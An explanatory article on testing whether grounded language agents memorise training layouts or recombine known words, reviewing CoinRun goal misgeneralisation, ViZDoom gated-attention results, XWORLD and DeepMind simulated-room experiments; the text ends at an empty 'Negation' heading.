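# Do language-instructed agents memorise training layouts or recombine what they know? Tests with unseen object combinations

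## Two explanations for a high score

A grounded language agent is a computer system that receives an instruction in words, observes a scene, and acts in it. It might be told to "go to the green torch" in a video game room, or to "put the bowl on the plate" using a robot arm at a kitchen counter. It is called "grounded" because, to follow the instruction properly, it has to connect a word like "torch" with some part of what its camera shows.

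Suppose such an agent reaches the torch in nineteen trials out of twenty. It may have recognised the torch, or it may have learned that the torch stands in the far left corner, where it stood throughout training. As long as the torch stays there, both explanations predict the same score. To distinguish them, researchers have to change the positions, the pairings or the words and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

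### Training and scoring

An agent picks actions using its policy, a function from the current observation $o$ and the instruction $\ell$ to an action $a$, written $\pi(a \mid o, \ell)$. In modern agents the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical weights. There are two main ways to train it.

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The reward for following an instruction can be very simple. In *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding* (Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2017), the agent receives a positive reward for reaching the named object and a negative one for reaching any other object. This reward depends only on where the agent ends up. If the torch is always in the far left corner, an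 agent that simply walks to that corner gets the same reward as one that looks for the torch.

In imitation learning, a policy learns from recorded demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot or a program that knows every position computes the right moves. The policy learns to output the same action from the same observation and instruction. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) writes the objective as the average discrepancy between predicted and expert actions over the demonstrations. *LA4VLA* (2026) points out that one demonstration can contain hundreds or thousands of image-action pairs but typically comes with a single instruction. Once the arm is halfway to the bowl, the images almost fully determine the next movement. *Heed* (2026) cites an analysis with a stronger result: once a policy is under way with one task, taking the instruction into account does not improve its imitation objective.

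Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and an instruction to movements. Developers usually build a VLA on a vision-language model pretrained on large amounts of images and text. They train VLAs by imitation, reinforcement learning, or both in sequence.

The usual score is the success rate, which is the share of trials, or episodes, in which the agent completes the task before time runs out. It combines target selection, which is choosing the instructed object, with execution, which is carrying out the movement. A robot fails at execution if it reaches for the right bowl and drops it, and at selection if it successfully lifts the wrong bowl. Both count as zero in the success rate, although only the selection failure bears on memorisation, so a test is much more useful if it also records which object the agent went for.

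### Layouts and combinations

A layout, or map, is the set of objects in a scene and their positions. Placement randomisation means drawing new positions for each episode from a stated region. The size of that region matters a lot. Moving a bowl two centimetres and moving it anywhere on the table both count as randomisation, but a fixed arm movement may well still work after a two-centimetre shift.

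A held-out combination is a pairing that researchers keep out of training, although both of its parts appear there. An agent might train on red torches and green pillars but never see a green torch. The pairing can also join a verb with an object, or an object with a place. Compositional generalisation is correct behaviour on such new combinations of familiar parts. It differs from coping with a new layout, and some researchers score the two separately. *SIMA 2* (2025), on an agent that follows instructions in video games, makes another distinction, between new tasks in familiar games and games that the agent never saw in training.

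A training set has full marginal coverage if every object, place and verb occurs in it at least once. Its pair coverage is the share of all two-way combinations that occur. A fair test of compositional generalisation needs full marginal coverage, since otherwise an agent might fail on "green torch" only because it never learned "green". It also needs pair coverage below 100%, so that some combinations remain unseen for the test.

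These tests draw on an idea that Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) called systematicity in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*. They held that anyone who can think one thought can also think others with related content, so a person who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They argued that networks of simple connected units do not explain this property, because such a network could in principle understand one sentence but not the other.

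### Two kinds of lookup

A lookup policy uses a cue to retrieve a stored place or movement, without locating the named object. Either of the agent's two inputs can serve as the cue.

If the agent chooses its destination from the instruction alone, its policy amounts to a table that matches each object word to a fixed place, such as "torch" to the far left and "pillar" to the spot by the door. The agent may still use the camera to steer round obstacles, so it can appear to be looking for the object. But moving the torch would not change where the agent goes.

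If the cue is the look of the scene, the table has one row per scene, such as "at the brown counter, reach forward and to the left", and the instruction has no effect. A policy like this can only score well when each scene comes with one task, or with one task far more often than any other, and robot benchmarks can come close to that. *LangForce* (2026) describes such a policy as learning $p(a \mid v)$, actions given vision, when the designers wanted actions given vision and language. In one experiment, a robot policy trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, averaged over 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for a version with instructions. Most of the score was therefore available without instructions, though this doesn't prove that the second version ignored them.

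### Four objects, four places

In an invented example, a room has four places (north, east, south and west) and four objects (a mug, a book, a lamp and a shoe), one in each place. The instruction names an object, and the agent walks to one of the places.

Suppose first that nothing ever moves. The mug is north, the book east, the lamp south and the shoe west, in training and in the test. A lookup policy keyed on the instruction scores 100%. So does a policy that looks for the mug. No number of extra trials will separate them. (A lookup keyed on the scene gets 25% here, since one scene has to serve four instructions. Give each instruction its own wallpaper and it gets 100% too.)

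If a tester shuffles the objects before every episode, with all 24 arrangements equally likely, the mug is equally likely to be in any of the four places. Always guessing north therefore scores 25% on average, as does the old lookup table or any other policy whose choice is independent of where the object stands. A policy that finds the object still scores 100%. Scores in between can be read roughly by assuming that a policy locates the object in a fraction $q$ of episodes and guesses in the rest. Its expected score is then $q + (1-q)/4$, so a score of 40% corresponds to $q = 0.2$, which means the policy locates the object in only a fifth of episodes.

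The lookup table's 25% is an average of 100% in the quarter of episodes where the mug is back in its old place and 0% in the rest. The tester can therefore drop that quarter and keep only the episodes in which the mug stands somewhere it never stood in training. On these held-out object-place pairs, the lookup table scores 0%, or near it if a real agent occasionally slips. Random choice scores 25%, and a policy that composes, combining what it knows about mugs with what it knows about the west side of the room, scores 100%.

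Memorisation can be subtler when training is more varied. Suppose each object appears in only three of the four places: the mug is never west, the book never north, the lamp never east, and the shoe never south. Nine of the 24 arrangements meet these restrictions, and across them each object appears equally often in each of its permitted places. Marginal coverage is complete and pair coverage is 12 out of 16, or 75%. A plain lookup table now gets only a third of the training episodes right, but a network could still get them all right by storing twelve separate facts, such as what a mug in the north looks like and what a mug in the east looks like. None of these facts applies when the mug is in the west. If the network then chooses a place where mugs appeared in training, it scores zero, and if it chooses at random, it scores 25%.

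A score reliably below chance points to memorisation, because a policy needs some stored information to avoid the right answer that consistently. A score at chance doesn't identify the cause, since the policy may have memorised, may never have learned the word "mug", or may see badly in the new lighting. Below-chance scores do occur in practice. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) reports an agent that picked the right one of two objects only 40% of the time when tested on new combinations.

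The lopsided rule can mislead when there are few trials or when the agent fails for reasons other than memorisation. An agent choosing at random among four places fails ten times in a row with probability $0.75^{10}$, about 6%, so ten straight failures are weak evidence; for twenty, the probability is about 0.3%. An agent that picks the right object and then gets stuck also scores zero, even though memory played no part. The 25% chance level assumes that the agent always arrives somewhere, and a low score is evidence of memorisation only when the wrong choices lead back to the old places.

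### What each explanation predicts

Outsiders can rarely work out an agent's policy from its weights, but they can change the test by moving the objects, recombining the pairs, removing the target, or giving a counterfactual instruction (a different but feasible instruction in an otherwise unchanged scene).

| Change | Lookup keyed on the instruction | Lookup keyed on the scene | Locating and recombining |
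|---|---|---|---|
| Objects move | Goes to the named object's old place | Repeats the old movement if the scene still looks familiar | Goes to the object |
| A familiar object stands in a place that is new for it | Goes to a remembered place; below chance | Repeats the movement from the most similar training scene | Goes to the object |
| The instruction names another visible object | Goes to that object's old place, and succeeds if nothing has moved | Carries out the original task | Goes to the newly named object |
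| The target is gone | Goes to the empty place | Goes to the empty place | Has no special pull towards the empty place |

Passing the swapped-instruction test in the third row shows that the agent's behaviour depends on the words, which rules out a pure scene lookup. But a lookup table keyed on the instruction would also pass, because the newly named object is still where it always was. Failing the test is more informative. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that robot policies, when asked for a different visible object, mostly picked up the original one.

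Moving the objects can expose both kinds of lookup if the tester moves them far enough and into arrangements that were not in training. With only 24 arrangements and four instructions, a large network could store all 96 right answers. New combinations of colours and shapes, or of verbs and objects, raise a further difficulty because "green torch", for example, may have no row in an instruction table. The lookup explanation predicts that the policy will then fail, but not whether it will use the row for "red torch", use the row for "green pillar" or do something else.

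Removing the target object differs from the other tests because it has no correct answer. Training rarely covers what to do when the mug is missing, so even a policy that locates objects may wander or pick up something else. The relevant result is whether the policy still heads for the empty spot, as the robot policy in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) did when it closed its gripper on air.

### The coin at the end of the level

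The simplest real illustration is CoinRun, a small platform game that involves no language. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduces the game as a way to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Obstacles, some of them moving, fill the space between. A program can generate any number of levels, so an agent can't rely on memorised routes.

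The terrain varies between levels, but the coin is always in the same place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels. The agents were neural networks that saw the screen's pixels and received no instructions. When the researchers then put the coin in a random accessible spot, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. This distinction is close to the one between target selection and execution.

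The agents had learned something other than "get the coin". Both "go to the end wall" and "keep moving right" fit their behaviour, so the researchers made the end wall permeable to tell the two apart. In all 114 episodes in which an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The agents had therefore learned a direction of movement, which is cruder than a remembered place.

The raw score would have hidden much of this. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A script that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The chance level in this game is therefore above one half, and the trained agent's extra 3.63 points may come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. A removal test points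 the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent's average reward hardly changed. However, Langosco and colleagues computed how often an agent blind to the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it somewhat less often than that. The coin may have attracted them slightly, but not nearly enough to make them turn back.

A little variation in the coin's position seemed to fix the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the moved coin far more often, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level's length during training, and their agents then coped with coins anywhere in the level. Variation helped less in a maze game, where a mouse had to find cheese that at first always lay in the upper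 right corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually widened the region in which the cheese could appear, but the mouse kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) partly explains why a few exceptions are enough in one game and too few in another. A level is distinguishing if the agent can lose reward there by heading for the usual place, and $\alpha$ is the share of such levels in training. If rewards are scaled so that each episode's total is between 0 and 1, a policy that always heads for the usual place loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average reward is therefore at most $\alpha$ below that of the best policy. Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the best average,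 and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can end on the place-seeking policy. When 2% of levels are distinguishing, learning to look for the coin raises the average reward by at most 0.02 per episode.

This proves that such a policy can come out of training. Whether it does depends on the network and the algorithm, and the measured thresholds vary. In three maze games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In two of the games, the agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the agent could mistake the dish for the goal, 1% was enough. The 2% figure from CoinRun therefore can't be assumed to hold in other games, and Langosco and colleagues did not test smaller non-zero shares in CoinRun.

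Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the share of distinguishing levels needed in training. A second process searches for levels on which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score, and trains the policy on more of those. In the maze with cheese in the corner, this reduced the share needed from about 10% to 1%, and lower still for some variants. The method amplifies distinguishing levels that the generator already produces. When the generator produced none, the method could help only if the process could also edit levels to move the cheese.

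## Finding objects in Doom: unseen maps and unseen instructions

CoinRun agents had one coin to fetch and no instructions to read. In 2017, Chaplot and colleagues set a harder task in ViZDoom, a platform that lets programs play the first-person shooter Doom. Their agent read an instruction such as "Go to the green torch" and had to walk to the correct object out of five. The researchers randomised the objects' positions and scored agents separately on training instructions and new ones.

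### Five objects in a room

The agent sees the room through a simulated camera and can turn left, turn right or move forward. An episode ends when the agent reaches any object or after 30 steps, so it can't try the objects in turn.

The room can contain torches, pillars, keycards, skull-shaped keys ("skullkeys") and suits of armour. They come in up to four colours, and torches and pillars can also be tall or short. Chaplot and colleagues wrote 70 instructions by hand, used 55 for training and held out 15. Some instructions name only a type ("torch") or a colour ("red object"), others combine size, colour and type ("tall green torch"), and ten ask for the smallest or largest object. For each episode, the program picks an instruction, places one object that fits it and adds four that don't, so the right answer to "Go to the red object" may be a keycard in one episode and a torch in the next.

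The task has three placement modes. In Easy mode, the agent always starts in the same spot, facing a row of objects in five fixed positions. In Medium mode, the agent's start is still fixed, but the objects can be anywhere within view. In Hard mode, the program places both the agent and the objects at random, so the target may start behind the agent.

In easy mode, the five object positions never change, but the objects that fill them do, and the target can be in any of them. The agent always starts from the same point, so it can memorise five routes and needs to look only to decide which one to take. In the other two modes, it also has to steer towards places it may never have walked to before.

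### What each test can rule out

Chaplot and colleagues defined two tests. *Multitask generalisation* uses the 55 training instructions on unseen maps, which have new random combinations of objects in random positions, to check that the agent has not memorised the training maps. *Zero-shot generalisation*, also on unseen maps, uses the 15 held-out instructions, which the researchers describe as attribute-object combinations that never occurred in training. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no practice on these instructions.

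The program draws new maps for both tests, although in Easy mode they are not strictly unseen. The instructions describe 18 different objects, which can fill five positions in about a million ways (18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14), and a long training run could repeat some of these arrangements. But a lookup table with a million rows is very different from the simple tables that multitask generalisation is good at detecting. A policy that uses only the instruction, or only the look of the scene, scores around 0.20 here, by the chance-level argument for shuffled objects.

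A follow-up study, *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning* (Chaplot, Lee and colleagues, 2019), measured both of these policies directly by training one agent that received only the text and another that received only the image. In Easy mode, each scored 0.20 on new instructions, so neither the wording nor the mix of objects was enough to identify the target.

They also ran the experiment in a simulated house, where the agent always started from the same spot and only the colours of the furniture changed between episodes. Because the furniture never moved, the blind agent could reach the right object in 63% of episodes on its training instructions. An agent with gated attention, the method Chaplot and colleagues introduced in 2017, scored 98% in the same house. Without the blind agent for comparison, this would have looked like good evidence that the agent found objects by sight.

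However, random placement doesn't make an agent combine the meanings of words. In *ACTRCE*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave one agent an arbitrary code in place of each instruction, so the codes for "green torch" and "green pillar" had nothing in common. They trained agents in a larger Hard-mode room with seven objects. After each episode, their training method describes the object that the agent reached and counts the episode as a success for that description. On unseen maps, the agent with arbitrary codes succeeded 80% of the time, the same as agents that read the words. It had learned each instruction separately, so it had no way to handle an instruction held out of training.

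This stops working when there are too many instructions to learn one by one. Chan and colleagues joined pairs of instructions with "and", so the agent had to visit two objects. In a five-object Easy room, the agent that read the words with a trained language network scored 0.97, while the agent with arbitrary codes scored 0.24. So multitask generalisation can put some pressure on an agent to reuse words, but very little when there are only 55 short instructions.

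### How gated attention works

The agent has to combine an image with a sentence, and Chaplot and colleagues compared two ways to do it.

In both, a convolutional network first turns the image into 64 feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid over the image, with high numbers where some visual pattern occurs. One map might respond to green things and another to torches. Together, the maps form a $d \times H \times W$ block of numbers, $x_I$, where $d = 64$ is the number of maps and $H$ and $W$ are the grid's height and width. A second network reads the instruction word by word and summarises it as a list of numbers, $x_L$.

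The baseline method, concatenation, flattens both into lists and joins them end to end:

$$M_{concat}(x_I, x_L) = [\mathrm{vec}(x_I); \mathrm{vec}(x_L)]$$

Later layers then have to learn from reward alone which words bear on which parts of the image.

Gated attention uses the sentence to turn feature maps up or down:

1. A small layer $h$ converts $x_L$ into 64 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each feature map. These are the gates, $a_L = h(x_L)$.
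2. The network copies each gate across the whole $H \times W$ grid, which gives a block $M(a_L)$ of the same shape as $x_I$.
3. It multiplies the two blocks number by number:

$$M_{GA}(x_I, x_L) = M(h(x_L)) \odot x_I$$

A gate near 0 blanks out its map, and a gate near 1 leaves it unchanged. A network with a memory of earlier images then uses the result to choose the next action.

This might help with new combinations. Suppose "green" opens the gate for the green map and "torch" opens the gate for the torch map. If the room contains a green torch, a green pillar and a red torch, adding up the open maps gives 2 at the green torch and 1 at each of the other two, even if the agent has never read "green torch" before. But the formula only determines which maps stay on. It doesn't add them up, so the later layers still have to learn that the target is where the open maps overlap.

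The trained gates look roughly as this explanation predicts. Chaplot and colleagues found one gate that opened for armour, another for skullkeys and another for pillars, and the pattern carried over to held-out instructions. This is evidence about how the network processes the instruction, but only the success rates can show whether the agent then walks to the right object.

### The scores

Each score below comes from 100 episodes. "Known" means training instructions on unseen maps (multitask generalisation), and "new" means held-out instructions on unseen maps (zero-shot generalisation).

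| Training method and fusion | Easy, known | Easy, new | Medium, known | Medium, new | Hard, known | Hard, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, concatenation | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Behavioural cloning, gated | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| DAgger, concatenation | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| DAgger, gated | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
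| Reinforcement learning, concatenation | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Reinforcement learning, gated | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Behavioural cloning and DAgger are both forms of imitation learning, and here the demonstrator is a program. In DAgger, the learner also steers part of the time, and the program labels the situations the learner gets into.

With reinforcement learning, gating makes almost no difference in Easy mode but a large one in Hard mode, where the agent with gating scores 0.83 and the agent with concatenation scores 0.24. The 0.24 is within about one standard error of chance, even though it comes from instructions the agent had trained on. The agent with concatenation therefore never learned the Hard task, and its score can't be used to judge whether it would have memorised or recombined. Its 0.12 on new instructions is below chance, but this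 isn't evidence of memorisation, because episodes that run out of time also count as failures.

The Easy scores are more informative about recombination. Both reinforcement-learning agents scored perfectly on known instructions and about 20 points lower on new ones. Since they could clearly reach all five positions, the loss must come mostly from choosing the wrong object or hesitating over an unfamiliar phrase.

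In the harder modes, the score also depends on searching and steering. Behavioural cloning with gating fell from 0.97 in Easy mode to 0.36 in Hard mode on known instructions. Chaplot and colleagues attribute this drop to exploration. The demonstrating program always knows where the target is and turns straight towards it, so the learner never sees an example of looking around. This explanation makes sense for Hard mode, but the score was even lower in Medium mode (0.30), where every object starts within view. The loss of the five fixed routes may matter as much as the need to search, though the experiment can't separate their effects.

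In *Grounding Complex Navigational Instructions Using Scene Graphs*, de Jong, Krishna and Agarwal (2021) trained gated agents in the same environment on longer instructions, such as "Go to the red column in front of the purple skull", and inspected a number of failures. Errors of execution and errors of target selection were about equally common. In execution errors, the agent identified the right object but bumped into another one on the way or couldn't find a route around an obstacle. In selection errors, it turned the wrong way when the target was out of view or walked to the object that the instruction mentioned only as a landmark. The inspection was informal and covered a different set of instructions, so the even split may not hold for the 2017 agents. Still, it makes it unlikely that the gated agent misunderstood the instruction in all of the 17% of Hard episodes it failed with known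 instructions.

### Does the gap shrink in harder modes?

With gating and reinforcement learning, the drop from known to new instructions is 19 points in Easy mode, 14 in Medium and 10 in Hard. A naive reading is that agents trained with more random placement recombine words better.

The sample is too small for that. A success rate $p$ measured over $n$ episodes has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 4 points for these scores when $n = 100$. The difference between two scores has a larger standard error. Approximate 95% intervals for the three gaps are 11 to 27 points in Easy mode, 4 to 24 in Medium, and −1 to 21 in Hard. The Hard gap could therefore be zero or as large as the Easy gap.

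Even if the gap did narrow, it could do so without the agent understanding unfamiliar instructions any better. If 17% of Hard episodes fail because the agent gets lost, they fail whatever the instruction was, so an unfamiliar phrase can only cause failures in the remaining 83%. A 19% loss from misunderstanding would then show up as a gap of about 16 points.

The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs or between instructions. With 15 held-out instructions, 100 episodes allow only six or seven each, so one misread phrase can move the score by several points. When Chan and colleagues reran the original code in Hard mode, they got 0.73 on known instructions and 0.71 on new ones, compared with the published 0.83 and 0.73. They had a limited computing budget and described the result as a failure to reproduce, but their gap between known and new instructions was 2 points,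 compared with the published 10.

The gap between unseen maps and unseen instructions also depends on the network. Sinha, B and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Based Natural Language Grounding by Navigating Virtual Environment*, kept the Doom environment and the training settings and replaced only the gating step. Their network turns the instruction into five filters, slides each filter over the feature maps, and passes on only the five resulting maps of where to look. It scored 1.00 on unseen maps and 0.95 on unseen instructions in Easy mode, 0.92 and 0.90 in Medium, and 0.86 and 0.83 in Hard, so the gaps were 5, 2 and 3 points. In Easy mode, its 0.95 on unseen instructions is too far above the original network's 0.81 to be explained by chance in a 100-episode test. An agent can evidently handle most of these instructions, and the original network's 19-point drop was partly due to its design.

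Sinha and colleagues report a result that may help explain this. In their network, but not in the gated one, adding "red" to "torch" changed the internal summary of the instruction in nearly the same direction as adding "red" to "keycard". A consistent direction for "red" would be useful to an agent that has to interpret the word next to an unfamiliar noun.

### How new were the new instructions?

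The 70 instructions include 16 pairs that differ only in word order, such as "tall green torch" and "green tall torch". These pairs make up 32 of the instructions. If one member of a pair was in training and the other in the test, success on the test instruction would show very little about recombination.

Taken strictly, the description by Chaplot and colleagues excludes this, since a reordered phrase is not an unseen combination of attribute and object. But their printed list doesn't mark which 15 instructions they held out, and the Chaplot and colleagues project page gives no split either, so neither settles the question. Anyone who wants an answer has to compare the instruction files behind the released code. For a sense of scale, if the researchers had drawn the 15 at random, five or six of them would be expected to have a reordered twin in training. (The printed list has 71 entries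 because "tall object" appears twice. This may be why Chan and colleagues, who used the same instructions, count 56 for training and 15 for testing.)

An instruction can be new to the agent even when the object it describes is not. A red keycard can be the correct target for both "Go to the keycard" and "Go to the red object", so an agent that has never been given the phrase "red keycard" may already have walked up to many red keycards. In that case, the test measures whether the agent can combine two familiar words, not whether it can recognise a colour and a shape that it has never seen together.

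The random choice of wrong objects raises a bigger problem, I think it is fair to say, than word order does.

An agent may need only half of a phrase to get the right answer. If the program draws the four wrong objects with equal probability and without repeats from those of the 18 that don't fit the instruction, an agent told to find the "red skullkey" can ignore "red", walk to any skullkey and succeed about 78% of the time, because most episodes have only one skullkey in the room. For "green torch" the same shortcut works about 59% of the time. The gated agent scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on new instructions, so it could have ignored one word in many of them. A stricter test would put a blue skullkey and a red keycard in every "red skullkey" scene, so that ignoring either word would halve the agent's success rate.

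### XWORLD: random mazes and a larger vocabulary

Fifteen held-out instructions and 100 episodes are a small basis for any conclusion. A two-dimensional maze called XWORLD offers many more of both. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018), in *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World*, generate each map at random on a grid of 7 by 7 squares. A map with 15 wall blocks and five objects from 119 types, for example, has more than $10^{27}$ possible layouts, so an agent has no realistic chance of meeting the same one twice. A program acting as a teacher gives about 570,000 commands in all, which send the agent to an object, to an object of a given colour, to a square near an object, or to the square between two objects. The teacher also asks questions, which the agent answers with one word.

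Yu and colleagues set two zero-shot conditions:

- **New word pairs (ZS1).** They withhold some pairings of an object with a colour, with a direction or with another object. The agent might know "east" and "avocado" but never have met them in one sentence. The Doom instructions test this kind of novelty, as do the colour-and-shape tests in DeepMind's simulated rooms.
- **New words (ZS2).** They withhold some object words from every command and question, and let them appear only as answers. The agent might learn to answer "watermelon" when asked what an object is, and then have to obey a command that contains the word.

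With half of the pairs or words withheld from training, the agent reached the right place in 84.3% of sessions with new pairs and 85.2% with new words, compared with 90.5% under normal training. The test ran for 50,000 sessions. Even if only a tenth of them counted towards a score, the standard error would be about half a point, so sampling noise does not explain the 5- to 6-point drops. The test also varied the withheld share from 12.5% to 90%, while the Doom study used one split. With 90% of the words withheld, the agent still succeeded about 60% of the time.

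The agent's design accounts for much of this. Yu and colleagues criticised networks like the gated one because they compress the whole sentence into one summary before combining it with the image, which makes the effect of an unfamiliar word unpredictable. In their own network, each word acts as a detector that scans the map, and the part that controls movement receives only the resulting map of places. The agent uses the same detectors to answer questions, so a word that it learned as an answer already works in a command. Two comparison networks without this link performed reasonably well on normal commands, but their success fell by as much as 80% on new words, even when only 12.5% of the words were missing from training.

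Random maps didn't prevent every shortcut. On commands of the "between two objects" type, one comparison network hardly got worse as more words went missing, even though it was supposed to be reading them. Yu and colleagues found that the network searched for any spot with an object on either side, without recognising the objects. This policy stores no layout and would pass any test that only moves objects around. Catching it reliably would require a second pair of objects elsewhere on the map, with a gap between them.

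### Bringing new words to Doom

Chaplot, Lee and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2019. Of the 70 Doom instructions, they used the 28 that contain "red" or "pillar" for testing and the other 42 for training. The agent could still learn the two words from questions such as "What color is the tall pillar?". This split keeps reordered versions of the same instruction together. For example, "tall red torch" and "red tall torch" are both in the test set because both contain "red".

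The gated network scored 0.27 in Easy mode and 0.18 in Hard mode, close to chance. Following an instruction that contains a word learned only from questions is harder than combining two words already learned from instructions, and the original design had no mechanism for it. These low scores therefore don't show that the network's 2017 scores came from reordered phrases.

A new network called dual attention scored 0.86 in both modes. It reserves one feature map for each word in the vocabulary, opens the maps for the words in the instruction, and adds them together to find where they overlap. The 2017 formula left this addition to later layers. The Easy score dropped to 0.14 when the researchers removed the word gates, and to 0.20 when they removed the step that focuses on a place.

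In a control experiment relevant to half-reading, they trained the dual-attention network on instructions alone, with no questions, so it could not learn what "red" or "pillar" meant. It still scored 0.63 in Easy mode on the 28 test instructions, about three times chance. Of those instructions, 25 contain a word the agent did know, such as "torch" in "red torch" or "green" in "green pillar". The most likely explanation is that it followed the familiar word, which was often enough to distinguish the right object from the four randomly chosen wrong ones in the room.

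## Simulated rooms: known verbs and adjectives applied to new objects

Every Doom instruction was to walk to an object, so only the description of the object could be new. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used simulated rooms to vary the action as well. For example, they taught an agent to find a helicopter and to lift a mug, then told it to lift the helicopter.

### New pairs of adjective and noun

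The first of these studies, *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017), used DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment that the agent sees in first person. The vocabulary had 40 shape words, such as "ladder" and "mug", 13 colour words, and a few words for patterns, shades and sizes.

Reinforcement learning alone was not enough to teach the agent these words, because an untrained agent rarely succeeds and is rewarded only when it does. Hermann and colleagues added auxiliary objectives, which are extra prediction tasks for the same network. The network uses stored experience to predict whether a reward is about to come and how much reward will follow. It also predicts the next image from the current image and action, and the words of the instruction from what the camera shows. The network can learn from these tasks even when the agent receives no reward,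 and the last task links words directly to views.

To test recombination, the researchers trained the agent on all the single words and most of the 520 possible pairs of colour and shape, then tested it on the remaining pairs. Hill's lecture slides, *Situated Language Learning with Policy Gradients*, give the split as about 400 training pairs and 120 test pairs (77% and 23%), while the 2017 paper gives it as about 90% and 10%. The agent could follow instructions containing the withheld pairs. In a second version, it never heard a colour or shape word alone, so it had to work out what "red" means from phrases like "red ladder" and "red mug". In a third version, the researchers taught it "larger" and "smaller" on 30 kinds of object and tested it on ten others.

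Hermann and colleagues reported these results as learning curves. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), whose study also produced the below-chance 40% score mentioned earlier, later gave firmer numbers for a similar test. They used ten colours and ten shapes in DeepMind Lab and withheld only the four pairs that join red or green with a hat or an ice lolly. Five agents, each trained from a different random start, averaged 97% on those four pairs.

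This test also requires agents to use the whole phrase, whereas in the Doom task they could often ignore half of it. The room held two objects, and the wrong one always shared either its colour or its shape with the right one. If both kinds of trial are equally common, an agent that reads only the shape word is right whenever the shapes differ and guesses when they match, so it would score 75%, well below the agents' 97%.

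### What a word comes to mean

Training can leave a word's meaning ambiguous, and the other words in the vocabulary then help determine how the agent interprets it. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, studied this with single-word instructions. Their agent started near the back of a room and had to bump into one of two objects at the front. The objects always stood in the same two positions, but the program chose their shapes and colours at random, so the word "pencil" did not indicate which side the pencil was on.

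The exceptions were "left" and "right", which an agent can follow while barely looking at the objects. Hill and colleagues measured activity inside the network and found that the visual part contributed less for these words than for any other kind of word.

The researchers then borrowed an experiment from child psychology. During training, the invented word "dax" always referred to a black pencil, and the agent saw no other pencils or black objects. In the test, it heard "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose the fork, while those that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words tended to choose the pencil. Both choices were equally consistent with the training data, just as "get the coin" and "keep moving right" were both consistent with the CoinRun levels.

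An agent that already knew 20 words learned new ones faster than an agent that knew two, even though both had already learned to see and move.

### Lifting and putting

For their tests with verbs, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues built a room in Unity, a game engine with simulated physics. The agent has 26 actions for moving, looking, gripping and lifting. To "find" an object, the agent must come within two metres and keep looking at it for five time steps without lifting it. To "lift" an object, the agent must hold it more than half a metre up for two seconds. A typical find instruction takes about 20 actions.

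The split works as follows:

1. The agent learns to find every object in a set of 43.
2. It also learns to lift 31 of them, mostly household things such as a mug, a comb and a pair of scissors.
3. Without further training, it receives instructions to lift the other 12, which are mostly toy vehicles.

Each trial puts two objects in random positions, and choosing the wrong one ends the episode without a reward. Memorising a location for the word "helicopter" therefore doesn't help an agent. Neither does repeating what it did with helicopters in training, because it only looked at them. The agents still lifted the new objects with near-perfect accuracy.

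In a variant of the test, the agent lifted all 43 objects during training, but only when told to lift something like "a green object". It was then tested on instructions like "lift a helicopter", in which only the wording was new. Accuracy was again near perfect, but this is weaker evidence of recombination than the result of the first version, in which the agent had not lifted the test objects during training.

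Putting objects somewhere is harder than lifting them. The room contained three small objects, plus a bed and a tray in random positions, and an instruction might be "put a pencil on the bed". The agent learned to lift all the small objects but to put only some of them on the bed or tray. When told to put the others there, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. An agent that picked an object and a destination at random would succeed in about one trial in six, even if it never dropped anything.

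To follow the instruction, the agent also had to select the right object, carry it to the right piece of furniture, avoid obstacles such as the head of the bed, and let go gently. All its experience of putting came from other objects.

### Negation

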